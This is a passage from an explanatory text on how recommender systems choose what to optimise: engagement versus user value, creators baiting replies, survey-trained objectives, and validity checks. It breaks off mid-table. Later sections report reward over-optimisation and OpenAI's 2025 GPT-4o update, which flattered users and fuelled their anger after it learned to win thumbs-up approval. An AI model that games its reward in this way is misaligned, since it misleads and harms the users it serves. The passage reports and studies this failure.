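| Items shown | Fans who pick something | Others who pick something | Average utility to fans | Average utility to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 84% | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| One of each | Nearly 100% | 76% | 9.00 | 1.41 |
| Two niche | Nearly 100% | 42% | 9.69 | 0.55 |

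Showing one popular and one niche item instead of two popular ones raises average utility from 1.86 to 2.17 but lowers the share of visits with a click from 84% to 78%. A service that maximises clicks has little reason to look for fans of niche items, because finding a fan raises that person's chance of clicking from 84% to 100% at most, and a click counts the same whether the item is worth 1 or 9. Besbes and colleagues prove that however much a service cares about the future, it maximises engagement by never showing a niche item if fans are rare enough.

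One proposed policy starts by showing one item of each type. After every visit, the service updates its estimate of the chance that this user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its initial value. The table compares this policy with always showing popular items, at three discount factors, when fans are very rare.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
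|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A service that gives enough weight to the long run loses almost nothing, because it soon stops showing niche items to most people who dislike them and can keep showing them to fans. Until then, pairing a niche item with a popular one limits the loss, because users who dislike the niche still pick something 76% of the time, compared with 42% when both items are niche.

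The size of the gain depends heavily on how much fans love the niche. In this model, rarer fans are always more enthusiastic, so an item for 1% of users is worth 99 to them. If it were worth only 9, even a service that could identify every fan in advance could raise average utility by only about 4%. The calculation also assumes a common scale for different people's utilities. In simulations with other distributions of taste, Besbes and colleagues found that a service could still raise utility substantially for a tiny loss of engagement, without measuring utility or being given the distribution of tastes. The service showed each user a mixture of item types for a fixed number of visits, and then whichever type that user had tended to choose. Because so little engagement is lost, the experiment is appealing even if the exact gain is disputed.

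X's ranking has a similar feature. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code could move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place in a feed, among posts with better predictions. But this boost gives a new post a chance to attract users, while the policy of Besbes and colleagues tests whether a particular user has an unusual taste.

### When creators respond to the weights

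In the model, the supply of niche items is endless, so creators keep making them however rarely anyone sees them. Real creators respond to what a platform shows. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that a platform can therefore harm its users in the long run by matching each one to the best item available today. Creators have their own skills, costs and aims, and each knows much less than the platform about what users want. The paper recommends mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who pursue their own interests. It sets out a research agenda but offers no formula for the weights.

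Creators can use a recommender's weights to work out which behaviours would raise their posts' scores most. Four days after X published its weights, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a summary for people who wanted to know what to post. Suppose a creator ends a post with "tell me why I'm wrong" and raises the chance of a reply from 1% to 3%. If replies have a weight of 5, this adds 0.1 to the score. If likes have a weight of 0.5, the creator would have to raise the chance of a like by 20 percentage points to gain as much, which probably means writing a much better post. The builder should therefore consider how easily creators can prompt a behaviour without providing value, as well as how closely that behaviour currently correlates with value.

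Re-estimating the weights from new data would help a little. Suppose users value the item behind 932 of every 1,000 replies, and creators then use bait to get another 1,000 replies, 300 of them on items that users value. The probability that a user values an item, given a reply, falls to $1{,}232/2{,}000$, about 0.62. An anchor could reveal this if baited users press "See less often" more. But replies in ordinary conversations would get less weight too, because the model can't distinguish them from baited replies.

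X seems to be trying to separate honest replies from baited ones. Mick reports that it now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that a post labelled as reply bait is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies. One of the switches isn't in the public code, so he couldn't confirm that the rule is active. The rule would leave the weight on honest replies unchanged, although creators will presumably look for bait that the labels miss.

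Negative weights can be manipulated in a different way, by a group that reports a rival's posts to bury them. Antipov explains that X's code makes this harder because a report affects the ranking only if the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed, and it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like that user. A group that shares a link to a post and reports it from that link should therefore have little effect on the ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that such a campaign could still influence moderation and other systems outside the formula.

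A platform could also keep its weights secret, since publishing them can help people game the ranking, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* acknowledges. But publishing them can also help users. Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on negative feedback, so anyone who read it could learn that marking posts "not interested" for a few minutes would improve their feed.

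## Training a recommender's objective on survey answers

A service that doesn't want to set its weights by hand can ask viewers what they thought of a small sample of videos, and train a model to predict what they would have said about the rest. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) describes surveys about how meaningful people find different friends, Pages and Groups, which Facebook used to update its ranking. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts or videos. The procedure has six steps:

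1. Word a question about a single item.
2. Ask it about a random sample of viewings.
3. Correct for the people who don't answer.
4. Train a small model to predict the answer from signals that exist for every item.
5. Add the prediction to the ranking formula.
6. Test the new ranking against the old one on randomly chosen users.

### Wording the question

A ranking trained on survey answers maximises whatever users were asked about. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a video feed run by Meta. Viewers in 18 countries said whether a video was worth their time (76,263 answers), how well it matched their interests (58,872) and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it (63,708).

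Suppose a viewer would give favourable answers about three videos with these probabilities:

| Question | Guide to a tax form | Episode of a serial | Clip of a favourite band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth your time? | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Matches your interests? | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Likely to return for more? | 30% | 80% | 60% |

A different video ranks first on each question. The tax guide scores low on the last question because a viewer who has filled in the form doesn't need another guide.

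In the real data, people's average answers about returning correlated with their answers about whether videos were worth their time (0.63) and about interests (0.58). For videos about learning, motivation and DIY, intending to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51).

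Small changes in wording also affect the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also said it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it doesn't distinguish good videos from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering one negative option ("not good") and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

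A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agree with their existing measures of quality, and former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Agreement with an existing measure is some evidence that a question works. But if the company picked the question because of that agreement, the answers aren't independent evidence that users share its view of quality.

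### Whom to ask, and who answers

Unlike likes, which users give to posts they choose, surveys cover only the viewings the service chooses to ask about. Bakhshi and colleagues asked about randomly chosen videos, including ones the viewer had skipped. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026).

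Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched enough of a video to judge it, which excludes anyone who disliked it immediately. Suppose 10% of viewers get past the opening of video A, and 90% of those are satisfied. For video B, 80% get past the opening, and 75% of those are satisfied. A has the better survey score, but for every 100 people who start each video, A satisfies 9 and B satisfies 60. A service that uses such a rule should also predict how many people will watch long enough to be surveyed.

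Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of views and gets a click on fewer than 2% of those, so it collects less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, it would need more than 600 million views to collect as many answers as Bakhshi and colleagues had about returning. Asking more often would bring in more answers but interrupt more people.

People who answer may also differ from people who don't. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok trains a separate model to predict each user's probability of answering, then weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, as recommenders do with missing ratings. They tested this on a model that predicts who will say "I don't like it". The model's AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen disliked video higher than a randomly chosen other one. Weighting raised the AUC from 0.74 to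 0.77 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.86 among the quarter of people least likely to answer.

Weighting the survey answers can also change the result of a test. When TikTok used its new model in ranking, the share of answers that reported sexual content fell by 1.44% without weights and by 3.9% with them.

Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the people who answered to resemble everyone who was asked. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every recorded characteristic, such as age, region and activity. The weighting worked for these characteristics, but as with ratings, it can't correct for anything that nobody recorded, such as how annoyed a viewer was. TikTok's test has a similar limit. Its reluctant respondents did eventually answer, so it can't be used to check whether the model is right about people who never answer.

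Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random. If a fifth of respondents pick yes or no by chance, a video that 90% of people like will score 82%, and one that 10% like will score 18%. The ranking stays the same if random answers are equally common for every video, but the gaps between scores shrink.

Asking is even harder for a small service. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research project that emails people a personalised selection of Associated Press articles. Many subscribers read the headlines and never click, so their behaviour may not show whether they liked the selection. The researchers therefore sent a short weekly survey, with a single question for each thing they wanted to measure. Very few people responded, and the researchers are considering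 whether to offer an incentive. Weighting the answers can't help much when there are so few, and a subscriber who neither clicks nor answers provides almost no evidence about what they want.

### From answers to a ranking score

With so few answers, a builder can't train a large model from scratch. Meta reported in January 2026 that it instead uses a small model for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. It asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and reduces the answers to yes or no. It then trains the small model to predict the answer from the outputs of its main ranking model.

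Reducing the scale to two values removes some noise, such as when a person gives a four one day and a five the next. But it treats a video that someone loves the same as one they quite like. Bakhshi and colleagues counted fours and fives as yes and ones and twos as no, and dropped the threes because including them made the predictions worse. Dropping the threes means that a video most people feel indifferent about is judged only by the few who had an opinion.

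Their model is a logistic regression, so its log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose that training produces

$$\text{log-odds of yes} = -1 + 8\,P(\text{like}) + 2\,P(\text{finish}) - 30\,P(\text{not interested}) .$$

| | Cookery video | Misleading teaser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of finishing | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 1% | 6% |
| Log-odds of yes | 1.3 | −0.8 |
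| Predicted chance of yes | 79% | 31% |

These weights do the same work as the ones in X's formula, but they come from viewers' answers instead of an engineer's judgement.

Bakhshi and colleagues then adjusted each video's ranking score according to its predicted chance of a yes, $\hat p$:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

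If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the cookery video gains 0.1 and the teaser loses 0.035. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would get a yes, and the lower one so that 60% of demoted videos would get a no. About 40% of demotions are therefore mistakes, which is a good reason to make the penalty small when $\hat p$ is just below the threshold. An engineer still has to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the survey doesn't show how much a yes is worth relative to the other terms in the formula.

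Kuaishou instead uses the answers to adjust its main ranking model directly. The model has a separate set of parameters for the answers, so that the far more numerous clicks and viewing times don't outweigh them. When Li and colleagues removed the part that keeps the answers separate in the model's lower layers, performance dropped more than when they removed any other component.

Meta compared its small model with the rule of thumb that it had used before to guess people's interests:

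| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched people's interests. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would have selected about 370, of which about 180 matched, while the new model would select about 410, of which about 260 matched. The old rule was a weak baseline, because predicting "no match" every time would have been correct 61% of the time. The new model's accuracy is about ten percentage points higher than that.

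Other platforms have found survey answers hard to predict. One told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable. Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's answers about returning had little in common with any of their recorded behaviour, which makes the answers worth collecting but hard to predict with a model that relies mainly on behaviour.

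### Results on live feeds

All three companies tested their systems on real users:

| System | Test | Change in survey answers | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (interests) | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues (returning) | 14 days | – | Visits per user +0.03%, likes +0.17%, "not interested" −2.6% |
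| Li and colleagues (satisfaction) | 7 days, in two parts of the app | Satisfied +0.9% and +0.5%, dissatisfied −0.7% and −1.1% | Viewing time +0.6% and +0.5% |

Bakhshi and colleagues describe their changes as percentage points, but they are presumably percentages, since visits per user is a count. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

The better survey answers show that the models can predict people's opinions well enough to improve a feed, but not that the companies asked the right question, since each company judged its system by the same kind of answer it had trained the system on. The changes in behaviour are more independent evidence. Engagement rose in all three tests, which is encouraging, although companies are more likely to launch and write about systems that don't reduce viewing.

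Bakhshi and colleagues also tested which answers predict whether someone comes back the next day. A model that used the person's last 28 days of activity, among other data, was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer to the question about returning raised this to 83%. For people with little recorded history, it raised accuracy from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other questions made a significant difference.

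Predicting who will come back isn't the same as finding videos that bring them back, which weakens what seems to be a strong argument for asking users about returning. A habitual user may say they are likely to return whatever they have just watched, so the answer can identify loyal users without identifying good videos. Including past activity in the model reduces this problem, though less so for people with little history. Meta's experience with Reels supports this distinction. Meta reports that every use of its interest model in ranking improved retention (how many people keep using the service), even though answers about interests hadn't helped to predict who would return.

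The 14-day experiment is better evidence because it changed which videos people saw. Visits rose by 0.03%, or three extra visits for every 10,000 (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%), which is much less impressive than the five-point gain in prediction.

### Whether coming back shows that users benefit

Retention is arguably better evidence of value than viewing time, because people usually decide whether to return to an app when they aren't scrolling through it. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self makes this decision, and stays away if it expects the visit to do more harm than good.

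Retention can also reveal dissatisfaction that clicks miss, but this can take months or years, and a two-week test would have misled both Facebook and YouTube. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to grow after three months.

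Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their results cover only the next day and a 14-day experiment, and don't establish any longer-run value. In an earlier version of the paper, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), they wrote of "optimizing for long-term effectiveness and retention", which they shortened to "optimizing for retention" in the published version. They still claim in the subtitle to capture "Long-Term User Value".

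In the earlier example of the two-selves model, making content more moreish cut the net utility of an average session from 4 to 1, but the user kept coming back because each visit was still worth something. A return therefore suggests that a visit is better than nothing, but not how much better. Even this assumes that people weigh up the decision, when they may open an app out of habit, because their friends are there, or because it sent them a notification. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, suggest judging a recommendation against the best thing the person would have chosen without it. Retention doesn't measure this, because nobody sees what a returning user would otherwise have done.

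A company benefits from return visits whether or not its users do. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that Meta's advertising revenue rose 22% in a year to $46.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and that better AI recommendations were a substantial cause. Meta would therefore have a reason to prefer a survey question about returning even if another question measured users' interests better. Users didn't necessarily lose out, since people may enjoy a better feed while also seeing more advertisements.

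There is little direct evidence of how ranking changes affect users' lives. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a ranking change intended to promote meaningful social interaction. It found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such experiments can't rule out wider effects, partly because ranking also changes what publishers produce.

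For an entertainment service, a lasting fall in retention is probably a useful warning, but a small rise is weak evidence that users are better off. For some services, a fall can be a good sign, because a person who finds a good job through a job site will stop visiting it.

### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

Job sites can't decide which jobs to show people just by asking which ones they like, because an employer also has to accept the applicant. Video services don't have this problem, since a viewer who wants a video can watch it.

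Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, studied this with the French public employment service. They started with two ways to rank vacancies. One scored how well a vacancy fitted the job seeker's stated criteria and profile, such as occupation, skills, distance and pay. The other was a model trained on past hires. On average, the hiring model's top vacancy came 2,027th in the ranking by stated criteria, and the top vacancy by stated criteria came 4,403rd in the hiring model's ranking. The median chance that an application would succeed was 2% for vacancies recommended on stated criteria and 6% for those recommended by the hiring model.

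To combine the two, the researchers assume that applying takes effort and that rejection is unpleasant, so people apply only when a job seems worth it. If $a$ is the chance that someone applies for a vacancy and $p$ is the chance that the application succeeds, the value of showing it to them is proportional to

$$p \times \big[-\ln(1-a)\big] .$$

The term in brackets reflects both how often the person would apply and how much they would gain from the job. It grows faster than $a$, because a job that someone is almost certain to apply for is probably much better than one they would apply for half the time. As in the logit model, inferring how strongly someone prefers a job from how often they would apply depends on the assumed shape of the noise.

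| | Chance of applying | Chance of success | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 50% | 2% | 0.014 |
| Decent job | 30% | 6% | 0.021 |
| Unappealing job | 5% | 20% | 0.010 |

A site that maximises applications would show the dream job first, and one that maximises each application's chance of success would show the unappealing job first. The formula favours the decent job.

The researchers ran two experiments by email. In March 2022 they contacted 102,314 job seekers, of whom 18,947 took part, and in June 2023 they contacted 150,000, of whom 30,973 took part. They randomly assigned each participant a list of vacancies from one of several algorithms. In the first experiment, people responded better to lists that combined stated criteria with hiring chances than to lists based on either alone.

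The second experiment added an algorithm trained on applications and another that used preferences, applications and hires to approximate the formula. Both did substantially better than the original two, especially in clicks and applications. The combined algorithm did slightly better on the formula than the one trained on applications, and came close to the best possible result.

The experiments confirm that both the appeal of a job and the chance of getting it affect whether people apply. The comparison by value is less certain because it relies on the model's assumptions and on estimated chances of success, not on how satisfied people were with the jobs they took. Bied and colleagues also rank vacancies separately for each person. If a site shows the same decent job to thousands of people, each person's chance of getting it will be well below 6%, and the site may have to spread its recommendations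 across more vacancies.

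## Checking the objective before and after it is used

Like the formula for ranking job vacancies, every learned objective depends on assumptions. A builder can test some of them before launch, but others fail only after the system starts acting on its estimates.

### Before launch

The easiest check uses simulated users. The builder picks a utility function, generates choices from it using the real menus and the real number of users, and tests whether the fitting procedure recovers it. Suppose A is worth 1.10 more than B, so simulated users choose A over B 75% of the time, and each simulated dataset contains 100 comparisons. The fitted gap has a standard error of about 0.23, so it should fall between 0.65 and 1.55 in about 95% of simulations. If it falls outside that range much more often than expected, something is wrong with the code. If it doesn't, the simulations still show how imprecise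 an estimate from 100 comparisons is.

The builder can then break the model's assumptions, for example by simulating viewers who never look at the bottom of the menu, and see how wrong the estimates become. Simulated people only behave in ways somebody thought of, so this check can expose a bad method but can't show that a method will work for real people.

Next, the builder keeps some real choices out of training and tests how well the model predicts them. If these are chosen at random, the model has already seen other choices by the same viewers about the same videos, which makes the test easy. A builder who expects new users or new menus should hold out all the choices from some users or some menus. As with ratings, noise limits how accurate any model can be. If people pick the better of two videos only 80% of the time, a model that predicts 78% of their choices has little room to improve.

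Finally, the builder refits the model under other assumptions and looks for decisions that change. Suppose a service values a documentary at 2.1 and a comedy at 1.8. A different noise distribution lowers both values by 0.5, to 1.6 and 1.3, and the service would still recommend the documentary. Different propensities change the values less, to 1.7 and 2.0, but reverse the recommendation, so the service should spend its money on a random sample of ratings. If it can't get one, it can use minimax regret.

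### Whether the estimate measures value

A model can pass all three checks and still predict behaviour that has little to do with what people value. Psychological and educational tests have a similar problem, since a pupil can score well on a reading test without reading well. Milli and colleagues, who proposed the anchor method, adapt five kinds of evidence from the 2014 edition of a standard American handbook on such testing.

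| Evidence | Example from testing | Example from a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A measure of socio-economic status that includes income should also include wealth | A platform that records only clicks can't capture much of what users value |
| Response process | High scorers on a reading test should be reading critically, and not just picking the longest answer | Users should press "like" because they value a post |
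| Internal structure | Students should do worse on the harder questions | A like should indicate more value than a click |
| Relations to other variables | A new depression scale should agree with older ones, and less with scales for other disorders | Estimated value should predict survey answers, and should not depend on the author's sex or race |
| Consequences | Students should do better in the classes that the test assigns them to | Complaints and departures should not rise once the system maximises the estimate |

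Each kind of evidence requires different work. If the content is inadequate, analyzing the existing data won't help, and the platform has to give users better ways to respond. To study response processes, researchers can ask students to think aloud during a test, and they could do the same with people scrolling through a feed.

Some results are hard to interpret. If estimated value doesn't predict survey answers, the problem may be the survey rather than the estimate. If the estimate is lower for posts by women, the model may be wrong, or it may have correctly learned that viewers are prejudiced. In the second case, the builder has to decide whether the ranking should repeat that prejudice. Evidence about consequences is available only after someone has used the estimate.

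### Selecting the errors

Maximising an estimate favours the options that the model overrates. Suppose that the true values of videos have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the model adds to each a random error with the same mean and standard deviation. If a service picks the video with the highest estimate, on average half of that estimate is error, however many videos there are to choose from (shown in the first pair of results in the table).

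| Videos to choose from | Random errors: estimate | Random errors: true value | 1% clickbait: estimate | 1% clickbait: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Random errors make the service overconfident, but a wider choice still helps viewers. In the last two columns, the model is exactly right about 99% of videos. The other 1% are clickbait, which it values at 5 when they are worth −2. This model would put at least 98% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order, so it would do very well on a held-out test. But a service that uses it to pick the best of 100 videos will pick clickbait 63% of the time. Accurate prediction on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a model is right about the unusual options a maximiser selects.

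Researchers measure this effect, called over-optimisation, by using a large language model to stand in for the public, so that they can look up the "true" score of any answer. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that the true score at first rises with the square root of the optimisation pressure, $K$, and then falls. $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's new and original behaviour. For a system that picks the best of $N$ answers, it is roughly $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

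Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no method that learns from $M$ comparisons can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}} ,$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, extra pressure can't raise this limit and may start to select errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. A builder who squares the number of comparisons can afford roughly twice the pressure.

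To test the formula, they collected up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a large reward model, trained smaller models on them, and had the smaller models pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest model, against 0.80 for $\sqrt{M}$), although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%.

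A model that does better on held-out data can be worse to optimise against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that an automatic judge would rate highly. Their reference was a large model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. They then trained smaller judges to imitate the reference. One of these, which wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, agreed with the reference on 83% of held-out pairs, up from 60% before training. When the reference rated the writer trained with this judge, the writer's Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, its best version would beat its final version about 85% of the time. A writer trained for the same length of time with the untrained version of the judge ended higher, at 542.

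Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but they produced writers with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Both papers use another learned model as the "truth", and when Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different reference model, the result was inconclusive. Their work does support checking the system's output against the reference throughout optimisation, because anyone who stopped checking at their writer's peak would have judged it excellent and missed its later decline.

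### ChatGPT's flattery update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company noticed the problem by 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version the next day.

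OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes flattery worse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI does not isolate how much of the flattery came from the buttons in either account.

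The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users. The measures in the user trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same approval it had learned to win. The expert testers' doubts were vaguer but depended less on that approval. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

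### When the system changes what people want

The errors described so far are in the estimate of people's preferences, but a running system can also change the preferences themselves. Suppose a viewer clicks on 60% of documentaries and 50% of angry political videos, but would click on 90% of the angry ones after watching them for a month. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click shows documentaries, but one that maximizes clicks over two months shows angry videos, because their click rate averages 70% over that period, compared with 60% for documentaries. By the end, the viewer does prefer angry videos, so the system's estimate is correct and a held-out test would confirm it.

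Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a recommender can also predict people better by making them more predictable, and cite simulations in which this happens. It is hard to tell from real logs whether the system has learned about its users or changed them.

In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a recommender would shift users' preferences and penalising it for unnatural shifts. They count a shift as natural if it would also happen with randomly chosen recommendations. If random videos would raise a viewer's clicks on angry videos from 50% to 55%, the system would be penalised for raising them above 55%. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the system should instead serve the preferences the user would have had without using it, so that it gains nothing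 by changing the user's actual preferences.

Ashton and Franklin object that neither proposal accounts for whether the user welcomes the change. Someone who comes to love opera through a music service has changed more than they would have with random songs, and may be delighted. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, which is an example of what they call a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. They argue that only meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from manipulation. A service could warn people how a recommendation might affect them, much as film classifications warn about content. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it.

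This seems right about what is missing, but it is less clear that anyone can supply it. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could manipulate meta-preferences too, although they think these are more stable. They also allow preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, so a builder needs a reason to stop at the second level. Interpreting people's answers about meta-preferences also requires the usual assumption that people are sincere and know themselves. Asking for consent is harder still, because tastes change over hundreds of videos and nobody can forecast the effect of one. A service could more easily ask users once a year which interests they would like to strengthen or weaken, and compare their answers over time. If a user's wishes have moved towards whatever the service showed most, that would at least be a reason to investigate.

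### A campaign that changed the recommender

Even a brief intervention can affect what a recommender learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips urging people to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

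The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second received a reminder. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had underestimated users' interest in celebrity videos until the campaign revealed it, and then changed their feeds to match. Several findings fit this account. After the campaign, the feeds shifted towards categories that celebrity fans tend to watch. People also watched what they were shown at a higher rate in most categories, with no clear link to celebrity content. Time spent on live streams, which a different system recommends, didn't change.

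Other findings fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's recommendations was about 4% higher than in the control group, but the share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% higher. The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the clips may simply have strengthened people's attachment to the app. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the recommender, one with the campaign data and one without, and give them to different users.

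Whatever the cause, a platform that runs such a campaign should keep measuring after it ends and mark the data so that later models don't treat them as ordinary behaviour.

### Measuring outcomes outside the objective

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers judged the rankings mainly by surveys that played no part in the ranking formulas. A browser extension sent the posts that each platform had selected to the researchers' server, which could reorder, replace or add to them. The server waited half a second before returning each feed, including the unchanged feeds of the control group, so that differences in speed couldn't explain the results. The researchers registered in advance their ten main outcomes and their plan to combine all five rankings.

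The study included 9,386 people. The main result was a fall of 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.051) in affective polarization, which measures how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, though this part of the index wasn't significant by itself at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues compare the reduction to two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization.

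They found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. The interval for well-being runs from −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, so the rankings can hardly have made people much happier or unhappier on average. The interval for news knowledge is more than twice as wide, so that null result is less informative.

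People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This result would still be significant if the researchers had applied the strictest common correction for testing ten outcomes, but the fall in polarization would not. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the rankings may have needed more testing with users, or that news about the other party may simply be unpleasant.

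Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The paper gives these as results for all five rankings, but reports almost identical numbers for two of them combined, so one set may be mislabeled.

Studies like this are expensive. The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, but only 3,739 completed the last survey. Even so, the study could reliably detect only effects on polarization larger than about 0.034 standard deviations. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the experiment couldn't show how politicians and journalists would adapt if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger in that case, which is plausible but untested.

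The five rankings didn't all do well on the same outcomes. Asterisks mark differences from the control group that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Moves constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
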